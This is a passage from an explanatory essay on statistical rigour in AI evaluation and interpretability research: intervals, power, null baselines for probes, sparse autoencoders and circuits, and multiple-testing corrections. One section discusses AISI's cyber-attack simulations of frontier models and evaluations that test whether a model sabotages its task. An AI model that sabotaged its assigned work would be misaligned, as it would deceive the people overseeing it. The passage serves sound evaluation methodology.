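( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

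| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 870 of 1,000 | 85% to 89% | 85% to 89% |
| 26 of 30 | 75% to 99% | 70% to 95% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% to 100% | 21% to 100% |

The last row applies to a circuit that researchers looked for in one model and found. That result is compatible with only 21% of models having the circuit, and even this figure assumes a random sample of models, which nobody has.

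Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. In their simulations with small samples of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. Its results depend on the starting assumptions, but they were still about as good as the normal method's, or better, when the researchers deliberately used wrong assumptions.

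Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. They too recommend error bars, and they accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Since common software computes the Wilson interval in one line, there is little reason to use anything else for a proportion of independent cases. For 1,000 prompts from 50 templates, though, switching from the normal to the Wilson interval moves its ends by less than 0.2 percentage points, while allowing for the templates makes it 2.6 times as wide.

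### Choosing n in advance

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with low power will probably miss a real difference between two methods, and may then report that they perform equally well.

To choose n, researchers first decide on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. They also choose a false-alarm rate α, usually 5%, and a power, usually 80%. The remaining ingredient is how much scores vary, which they estimate from earlier data. Miller's formula for comparing models A and B on the same questions is

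n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the squared term is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score on one question varies between attempts, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per question. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9, scores don't vary between attempts, and δ is 3 percentage points, which gives n ≈ 969. Halving δ would quadruple n.

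Asking each question several times lowers the smallest detectable difference, but the number of questions limits the gain. Miller calculates that, with 198 questions and answers that vary between attempts, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to about 6.6. When computing the error bar, authors should not count ten answers to one question as ten questions.

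The formula gives the number of independent questions needed. Researchers who plan to use 20 prompts per template, and expect a ρ of 0.3 for the differences between models, have to multiply 969 by 6.7, which gives about 6,500 prompts from 325 templates. With one prompt per template, they would need only 969 prompts, but also 969 templates. For most interpretability experiments on open models, running more prompts takes little compute, and writing varied ones is the harder part.

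### Three attempts out of ten

Safety evaluations often can't use large samples. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an Anthropic model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

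In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. The new checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Six successes in 10 attempts is weak evidence of an improvement over 3 in 10. The 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 of 10 and 31% to 83% for 6 of 10. Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. Given the total of 9 successes in 20 attempts, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that chance alone would split them at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 (p ≈ 0.37).

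A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test with ten attempts each would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. Miller's formula gives about 40 attempts per checkpoint for 80% power, and Fisher's test would need slightly more because it is conservative, as Bowyer and colleagues note. Their Bayesian method, applied to the same counts, gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate, but these 20 attempts are weak evidence of how much higher it is.

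The results were similar in AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower". The April version never finished it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's April post doesn't give how many attempts the April version made. If it made ten, a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten about 5% of the time.

AISI published no confidence interval for the 3 out of 10 result. Its chart of steps completed shades the range from the worst run to the best, which isn't a confidence interval because it tends to widen as runs are added, while a confidence interval narrows. But readers can calculate the interval themselves because AISI wrote "3 out of its 10 attempts" instead of "30%".

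None of these intervals applies to other networks. For a claim about company networks in general, n is the number of simulated networks, and AISI has two. AISI also warns that its simulations lack the active defenders that real targets often have.

### No events in 100 runs

Evaluators also look for behaviour they hope never to see, such as a model sabotaging its task. Suppose they run a model 100 times and see no sabotage. If the true rate per run is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 3%. After n clean runs, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

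A rate just under 3% would mean nearly 30,000 incidents in a million uses. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 runs without an incident. A report that no sabotage was observed therefore means little unless it gives the number of runs.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the check catches every incident. If the 100 runs are ten repeats of ten scenarios and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the effective sample size is 27, which raises the limit to roughly 11%. Evaluators have to estimate ρ from related tests in which the behaviour did occur, because the results of the clean runs don't vary within or between scenarios.

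### An interval that spans 8.5 to 55 hours

METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Human experts first establish how long each task takes a person. METR then runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve relating success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

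In May 2026, METR published a time horizon estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or longer. The headline sample size is 228, but a strong model completes nearly all the shorter tasks, so they provide little information about where it begins to fail.

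Adding tasks would have helped more than adding runs. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an earlier model, GPT-5, succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it succeeded about half the time on the rest, the correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) is roughly 0.67. Six runs of one task then provide about as much information as 1.4 independent tasks.

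METR had already had this problem with Claude Opus 4.5. In January, METR (2026) published a note on the limits of its estimates, which gave that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note, it was unclear whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A week later, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. Mythos Preview then reached the top of the enlarged suite's range too, and METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

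AISI has the same shortage in the separate set of cyber tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. Only six of them take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every run. Counting each task once, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 61% to 100%. AISI computes its error bars by resampling both tasks and runs, which accounts for the similarity between runs of the same task. It published both the number of long tasks and the resulting wide intervals.

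## Testing a result against a null baseline

To test a result against a null baseline, researchers run the same method on versions of the experiment that lack the claimed structure and compare those scores with the real one. A confidence interval can't replace this comparison, because a probe's score on a network with random weights can also have a narrow interval.

### The procedure

Suppose researchers claim that training gave a language model a representation of truth at layer 12, because a probe there gets 87% accuracy. The test has four steps:

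1. Choose the number to compare (the statistic) before seeing the results. Here it is the probe's accuracy on statements it was not trained on.
2. Build B null versions of the experiment. For this claim, they could be 100 networks of the same design, each with different random weights.
3. Run the whole method on every null version, with the same statements and the same kind of probe.
4. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the real one, and turn the count into a p-value.

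"The whole method" in step 3 includes every choice the researchers made. If they tried all 32 layers of the model and reported layer 12 because it did best, they have to try all 32 layers of each random network and keep the best one. If they tuned the probe's settings on the real network, they have to tune them again on each random network. Otherwise the searching and tuning give the real score an advantage that has nothing to do with truth.

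A fair comparison with a null baseline may require different training times. *Stoicheia* (2026), which describes a model for restoring Ancient Greek texts, compares networks that start from pretrained weights with networks that start from random ones. A network that starts from random weights is usually still improving when the pretrained one has stopped, so training both for the same number of steps would exaggerate the value of pretraining. The researchers instead trained each network until it stopped improving.

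### The p-value and the added 1

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed one) / (B + 1)

If two of the 100 random networks reach 87%, p is 3/101, or about 0.03.

The added 1 stands for the real score. If there is nothing to find, the real network is one more draw from the same source as the null networks. With 100 null networks, there are 101 scores, and the real one is equally likely to have any rank among them. Its chance of being in the top three is therefore 3/101, as the formula gives. Without the added 1, a real network that scored higher than every null network would get a p-value of 0, even though with 20 null networks this would happen by chance one time in 21.

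The smallest p-value the test can give is therefore 1/(B + 1).

| Null versions (B) | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 79 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 |

Readers need B, the number of null runs, to make sense of the p-value. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 shuffles to test probes for word categories in Pythia-160M, and explains that p ≤ 0.05 there means beating all 20. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for meaningful features in three trained models and compared each with only one random network. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the random ones 0.60 to 0.68. The gap is wide, but a single random network doesn't show how much random networks vary, and the p-value could not have been below 0.5.

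Other tests have similar limits. In a sign-flip test, researchers randomly swap the two members within some of their n matched pairs of runs and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the one they observed. There are only 2ⁿ possible combinations of swaps, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/2ⁿ. With five pairs, this limit is 0.0625, so the p-value can't reach 0.05 however large the effect is. *Stoicheia* marks p-values at this limit so that readers don't mistake them for evidence of weak effects.

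Because every very strong result gets the same minimum p-value, it helps to report an effect size as well:

Z = (observed score − mean null score) / standard deviation of the null scores

Two results can both have p = 0.0099 even if one has a Z of 3 and the other a Z of 25. The raw difference between the scores is also worth reporting, because a difference of half a percentage point can give a large Z if the null scores hardly vary.

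### What each null rules out

The table lists five common null versions.

| Null version | What it keeps from the real experiment | What a higher real score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The probe would do as well with arbitrary labels |
| Full re-initialisation | The network's design and the inputs | The design and the inputs produce the score without training |
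| Re-initialised blocks, embeddings kept | The trained word embeddings as well | The embeddings alone produce the score |
| Random rotation of activations | Distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would do as well |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network learned early on | Early training is enough |

Most of these baselines take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that none requires retraining when researchers analyse an existing network, and that several need at most one pass through it.

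Shuffled labels are usually the easiest null to beat, because any real connection between the inputs and the labels is enough, even a superficial one. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compared pairs of networks to see whether they treat the same words as similar. The researchers shuffled the words 1,000 times, swapping only words of equal length so that length couldn't explain a match. Every pair beat all 1,000 shuffles, even the pairs that included an untrained network. An untrained network hasn't learned what words mean, so beating the shuffles isn't evidence of learned meaning. The researchers therefore also compared each trained network with the untrained one, and highlighted only scores that exceeded the untrained network's by more than two standard errors.

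Restricting the shuffle can also control for a suspected confound. If animal names tend to be rare words, a probe may appear to recognise animals when it only detects rarity. *Learning to Read Out* shuffles labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type, so rare words keep their share of the "animal" labels in every null run. A probe that detects only rarity then does equally well on the shuffled labels.

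Full re-initialisation gives every weight a new random value. *The Signs Were Always There* reports that random networks scored above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and attributes this to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. An embedding is the list of numbers a model assigns to a token before the first layer. Trained embeddings are already informative. For example, those of "Paris" and "Lyon" are more alike than those of "Paris" and "butter". A trained model may therefore beat a fully random network only because its embeddings are informative. To test a claim about the layers, researchers keep the trained embeddings and randomise the layers after them, called blocks.

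"Randomly initialised" can mean several things, so researchers have to report which weights they redrew and how. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) does this well. Its untrained networks keep the trained input embedding and final normalisation step. In one family of networks, the researchers draw the weight matrices from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and set the remaining parameters to neutral values. In the other, they draw all the block parameters at random. They state that σ = 0.02 is the default for these models in a widely used software library and explain how they set the random seeds.

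Randomly rotating the activations is useless as a null for linear probes. A linear probe computes w·x, where x is the activation and w is the list of coefficients. If R is a rotation, then (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x, so a probe retrained on the rotated activations can learn Rw and get exactly the same score. Every null score then equals the real one, and the p-value is 1. Rotation is the right null for claims about particular axes, such as "neuron 301 responds to bridges". If the best axis after a random rotation picks out texts about bridges just as well, the neuron's axis is not special.

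A partly trained checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Early checkpoints have typically learned which words are common and which tend to occur together, but can't yet do harder tasks. If a probe does as well on an early checkpoint as on the finished model, the structure it detects can't by itself explain an ability that appeared later. Checkpoints from one training run are not independent draws, so researchers can't put 100 of them into the p-value formula. Plotting the score against training time is more useful.

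### When the null breaks too much

A badly chosen null can produce false discoveries. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examined claims about routing signals in image models. These signals are intermediate numbers the model computes, for example to decide which of its parts should process an image. Probes that read both the routing signals and the model's confidence often predict its mistakes better than probes that read confidence alone. Researchers commonly conclude from this that routing contains extra information about mistakes.

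Liang and colleagues built a case where that conclusion is false by construction. They kept the real images, confidence values and routing signals, but replaced the correctness labels with random draws that depended only on confidence. Routing still appeared to give a gain in 308 of 600 evaluations with a small neural-network probe, but in none with a linear probe.

Comparing with shuffled routing signals, the usual control, did not solve the problem. The neural-network probe did better with the real signals than with shuffled ones in 308 of 1,920 evaluations. Shuffling breaks the link between routing and confidence as well as the link between routing and mistakes. The claim concerns only what routing adds once confidence is known, so a proper null has to keep the link between routing and confidence. Shuffling only among images with similar outputs barely reduced the number of false alarms,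 from 308 to 293.

Most of the false gains came from a software default. The program kept the version of each probe with the best accuracy on a validation set, but the researchers compared probes by log loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence. In training runs of 100 passes through the data, the confidence-only probe reached its best accuracy at pass 18 on average, but its best log loss at pass 56. For the probe with routing signals, the two were much closer, at passes 37 and 42. The confidence-only baseline was therefore undertrained, which made the routing signals appear to help. When Liang and colleagues used log loss both to select the version and to compare probes, the false gains over the confidence-only probe fell from 528 of 1,920 to none, and those in the shuffled comparisons fell to 27 and 26.

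They also tried a null that fits the claim better. They estimated how routing depends on the model's outputs and reassigned the routing signals among images while preserving this dependence. With 79 reassignments and the p-value formula above, this test gave a false alarm in 59 of 3,840 evaluations. The test's reliability depends on how accurately they estimated the dependence, so they measured its error rate.

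### Three probing experiments

Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard first posted *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* in December 2025 and revised it in November 2026. The paper, listed on the ICML 2026 website, applies the test to three standard probing tasks in an appendix. Each experiment compares a trained network with 100 null networks (20 in the first version) and scores the probes by ten-fold cross-validation, which uses each tenth of the data once as the test set.

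| Task | Network and data | Null networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | BERT, 1,000 sentences | Re-initialised | No layer beat them |
| What part of speech is each word? | BERT, 500 sentences | Re-initialised | Only the middle layers beat them |
| Where on Earth is this place? | Pythia-160M, place names | Blocks re-initialised, embeddings kept | The final layers beat them |

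Every layer of BERT beat guessing on film reviews, but none beat the random networks. The gap between BERT and the random networks grew steadily towards the later layers.

Part-of-speech tagging gave a mixed result. Earlier work had found that BERT's middle layers do best on this task. Those layers still beat the random networks, but by much less than they beat a rule that always picks the most common tag.

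The third experiment repeats one by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had probed language models for the latitude and longitude of places. The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. Always guessing the average location scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. The embeddings alone, before any layer, gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 0.38. (The first version of the paper gave 0.12 for the embeddings, which contradicts its statement that random blocks lowered the score to 0.38.) The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was unmistakable, with a Z of about 25. Pythia's layers add some information about location, but much of it is already in the embeddings. A comparison with guessing would have attributed all of it to the layers.

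### Why a failed test does not show absence

The probes could decode sentiment from every layer of BERT, but they could also decode it from the random networks. The test failed, so the experiment gives no evidence that training made sentiment easier to decode. This does not mean that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

Information theory makes the same point in general form. If Y is the label, X the input text and h(X) the activation at some layer, then

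I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. No layer can contain more information about the label than the text did. Layers can only lose information or rearrange it, and a claim that a layer "represents" sentiment is really a claim about how accessible the information is to a particular kind of probe.

A result can also fail the test because the test is too weak. BERT's later layers might have passed with more test sentences, since a score from 1,000 sentences is uncertain by a point or more. Adding null networks helps less, because it makes the p-value finer and the estimate of the null spread more accurate but doesn't reduce the spread.

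Researchers can measure a test's sensitivity by planting a signal of known strength and counting how often the test detects it. Liang and colleagues did this in two settings after fixing the software problem. The repaired comparison, which had given no false alarms, detected a weak planted signal in 0 of 20 attempts in both settings. The test that preserved the link between routing and outputs detected the same signal in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. A paper that used only the repaired comparison could have wrongly reported that routing adds nothing. A report of no effect is much more informative when it includes the test's detection rate.

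### Testing 144 attention heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A researcher who tests all 144 heads for some property at a significance threshold of 0.05 should expect about seven (144 × 0.05) to pass even if none has the property. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be over 99.9%. The dead salmon fMRI study found false positives for the same reason, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

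The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. It works badly with null runs because their number limits how small the p-value can be. No head could pass with fewer than 2,879 runs, and few people will do that many if each one means processing a large dataset with a new random network.

Taking the best score in each null run avoids this:

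1. In each null run, score all 144 heads and keep only the highest score.
2. Compare the best head in the real network with these B highest scores, using the same p-value formula.
3. To claim other heads as well, require each of them to beat the same bar, which is exceeded by the best head in only 5% of null runs.

Suppose each head's score is its accuracy on 100 statements, half of them true. A head that guesses gets 62 or more right about 1% of the time, so 62% accuracy looks convincing for a single head. But the best of 144 guessing heads typically gets about 63 right, and if the heads are independent, it gets 62 or more in 78% of null runs. A head needs to get 68 right to beat the best guessing head in at least 95% of null runs.

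Heads in the same layer read the same activations, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Scores in each null run are correlated in the same way, so a threshold based on the maximum score in each run accounts for the correlation without researchers having to estimate it. Bonferroni's correction ignores the correlation and is often stricter than necessary. If some heads score much higher than others on random networks, they will set the threshold for all of them. Researchers can prevent this by converting each head's score to a z-score against its own null scores before taking the maximum.

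The same problem affects layers. BERT has 12, so a Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0042, but the smallest possible p-value with 100 random networks is 0.0099. No layer in the part-of-speech experiment could pass this correction, however well it performed. Comparing BERT's best layer with the best layer of each random network would be a fair test.

With only a few planned comparisons, Holm's correction is a better choice than Bonferroni's. It multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) used it on twelve comparisons of how well networks match recordings of human brain activity. Before correction, networks trained on simple English stories beat networks with random weights on three of four datasets, with p-values of 0.016, 0.018 and 0.027. Correction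 raised these to 0.145, 0.145 and 0.186, and the paper reports that no comparison with random weights remained significant. Two comparisons between networks trained on stories and networks trained on computer code did remain significant, so the evidence is stronger that the choice of training text matters than that training helps at all. This is odd, and the likely reason is that the paper used only a few random networks, which left a wide margin of error.

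Corrections for multiple testing work only if researchers count every test they ran. Someone who tried every combination of three prompts and two metrics on each of 144 heads has run 864 tests, and has to repeat the whole search in every null run.

### Earlier randomisation tests

Researchers tested saliency maps against random networks years before they did the same with most other methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests. The first re-initialised an image classifier layer by layer, starting from the output, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. The second compared the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should look different in both cases. Some methods passed, including plain gradients, which measure how strongly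 the output responds to each pixel. Others, such as Guided Backpropagation, failed because their maps still outlined the objects in the picture, much as an edge detector would.

These maps had persuaded people because they looked right. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses saliency as one of two case studies of how relying on intuition had produced illusory progress.

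Several replies disputed what the tests had shown. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), answering a companion paper, argued that the maps of trained and random networks looked alike partly because the analysis ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. When they included the signs and left out pixels that scored zero by construction, the two networks' maps were uncorrelated for their own method, integrated gradients. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed the similarity to the choice of task. If the object is the only thing in the picture, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it, and the resemblance is little evidence about the method. Binder and colleagues (2023) found that re-initialising from the top leaves the strongest activations in the lower layers largely in place, so even a good map should not change completely. They also found that uninformative,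 noisy maps pass the test easily.

The replies leave the basic idea intact, but they show that whether a method passes can depend on the statistic, the task and which layers are randomised. Binder's noisy maps also show that sensitivity to the weights is only a minimum requirement.

For probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worried that a powerful probe could learn a task by itself and take little more from the network than the identity of each word. For part-of-speech tagging, they therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Cat" might always be tag 7 and "ran" always tag 2. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. They defined

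selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe and a larger neural-network probe both predicted real parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. On random tags, the linear probe got about 71% and the larger one about 93%, so their selectivities (accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random tags) were roughly 26 and 4 points. The larger probe's 97% was weak evidence about the network being probed, because the probe could learn random tags nearly as well.

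An ordinary shuffle would not have revealed this. It gives each occurrence of "cat" its own random tag, so memorising words doesn't help, and even the larger probe would score close to chance. The control task is a harder null because it gives every occurrence of a word the same random tag, which the probe can memorise.

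## Null baselines for sparse autoencoders, circuits and steering vectors

A probe produces one accuracy figure, which researchers can compare with the accuracy of a probe trained on a random network. Sparse autoencoders, circuits and steering vectors are harder to test because papers use each of them to support several claims, and a null baseline for one claim may be irrelevant to another.

| Claim | Suitable null |
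|---|---|
| These SAE features reflect what the model learned | SAEs trained on a network with random weights |
| Training the SAE found these features | SAEs with some parts fixed at random values |
| This circuit carries out the task | Random circuits, and the same search on a random network |
| The network implements this algorithm | The same kind of mapping fitted to a random network |
| This direction controls a behaviour | Random directions that disturb the network equally |

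### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they used the trained model, the same model before training, and two versions with weights redrawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones. One of the redrawn versions kept the trained embeddings. They also ran a control that should fail, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

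The automated interpretability scores covered 100 latents from each SAE. In the version used, a language model read texts with some words marked and used a latent's description to judge whether the latent was active on the marked words. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance.

Random networks do well on this test because they still process the same word in much the same way each time. Suppose an input x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z as sparse as before, so an SAE can still find it. In the random Pythia networks, Heap and colleagues found latents that respond to single words such as "small", "tasks" and "papers". Such latents are easy to describe, and the descriptions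 predict their activations well.

A different statistic did separate the networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token t. A latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it stayed low. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions.

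The paper's first version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and SAE researchers objected to the implied criticism. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one person quoted blamed the evaluation method and predicted that features from random networks would be of much lower quality. Another poster noted that all three random-network features shown in the appendix responded to single tokens. Anthropic published a similar check in 2023, which is also quoted in the thread. Its researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token features, but could not make much sense of the others.

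The entropy result supports these replies, and Heap and colleagues write that they don't claim SAEs learn nothing from training. They also cite cases where a random network scored lower, including Anthropic's one-layer model and a study of models trained on chess games. In their own experiments, the gap was wider in small models than in large ones. They measured the spread across training seeds only for the 70-million-weight model, so the results for the large models, where the overlap is most striking, have no error bars.

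A high average interpretability score therefore isn't evidence that the model learned the features in training. A paper can still claim that the model learned the features behind particular latents, if those latents respond to varied words with a common meaning and the same method finds nothing like them in a random network.

### SAEs with frozen parts

A random network tests whether the features come from the model's training. The SAE has its own training too, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an SAE's performance depends on it. An SAE has two parts. The encoder reads an activation x and decides how active each latent is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents' directions:

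z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines for SAEs on the trained model Gemma-2-2B:

- Frozen decoder: they drew the latents' directions at random and never updated them. The encoder trained as usual.
- Soft-frozen decoder: they drew the directions at random and let them move a limited distance. After each training step, they pulled back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value had fallen below 0.8.
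- Frozen encoder: they drew the encoder's weights at random and never updated them. The SAE learned only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent becomes active.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability, explained variance, sparse probing and causal editing. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. For sparse probing, they pick the single latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measure how accurately it classifies them. For causal editing, they replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The editing score averages how well the edit changes the one fact and how well it preserves the others.

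The table gives three of the scores for layer-12 SAEs of a common design, BatchTopK. On average, 160 of each SAE's 73,728 latents were active at a time (L0 = 160).

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

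On automated interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. These scores come from 200 latents and a single training run of each SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline reaches both 0.69 for probing (the frozen decoder) and 0.73 for editing (the soft-frozen decoder). Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the other 19 comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

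The soft-frozen decoder can also move far from its random starting directions. A cosine limit of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. A direction that turns this far can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen SAE can learn a great deal about where the useful directions are. A stricter limit of 0.95 is a better test, and it lowered explained variance to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and editing to 0.68.

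It also matters which part of the SAE is frozen. Automated interpretability and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its good scores on these tests don't show that random latents are interpretable. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a closer null. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Its probing accuracy of 0.64 is more worrying, because its advantage over guessing is more than 60% of the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary inflates this accuracy, since some of tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. Picking the best of 144 attention heads causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

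An SAE that fails completely can still score almost as well on editing as a trained one. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.50, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, while the trained SAE scored 0.527. This is probably because an edit with no effect fails to change the target fact but leaves the others alone, which averages to about 0.5.

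### Weak metrics or weak features

These results could mean that the features are good and the scores fail to detect it, or that the scores are right and training an SAE adds little. Comparisons on real models can't show which explanation is correct, because nobody knows what the true features are.

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs they tested reached an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8.

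This is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, so it counts against both the metric and some of the SAEs. It is less clear how far the finding carries over to language models, whose features don't activate independently as the artificial ones did. For example, on real activations, frozen versions of the TopK SAE did about as well as the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded on the artificial data because the setup was simple. But the frozen and trained versions would also score alike if TopK found real features in Gemma too and the scores didn't reflect them.

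Null baselines provide stronger evidence against the metrics than against the features. Heap and colleagues showed that entropy separates trained from random networks when interpretability scores don't, so the usual scores miss at least one difference between them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE train the three frozen baselines on the same data and report the gap between the new SAE and the baselines on each score, with several seeds where possible. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so one set of baselines adds about 36 GPU-hours.

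### Random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for circuits and applied them to six published examples. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the input from every connection outside it, usually with activations from a slightly altered prompt. A circuit is faithful if its scores on the task stay close to the full model's.

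One test of a circuit's faithfulness compares the published circuit with a null of 100 random circuits. These are built by combining random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit has a chosen number of connections. The published circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 to conclude with 95% confidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits.

Two of the published circuits are from GPT-2 small. One supplies the name "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Two other circuits are from smaller models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the other predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code. These were also more faithful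 than random circuits, but the random circuits contained 30% of the connections.

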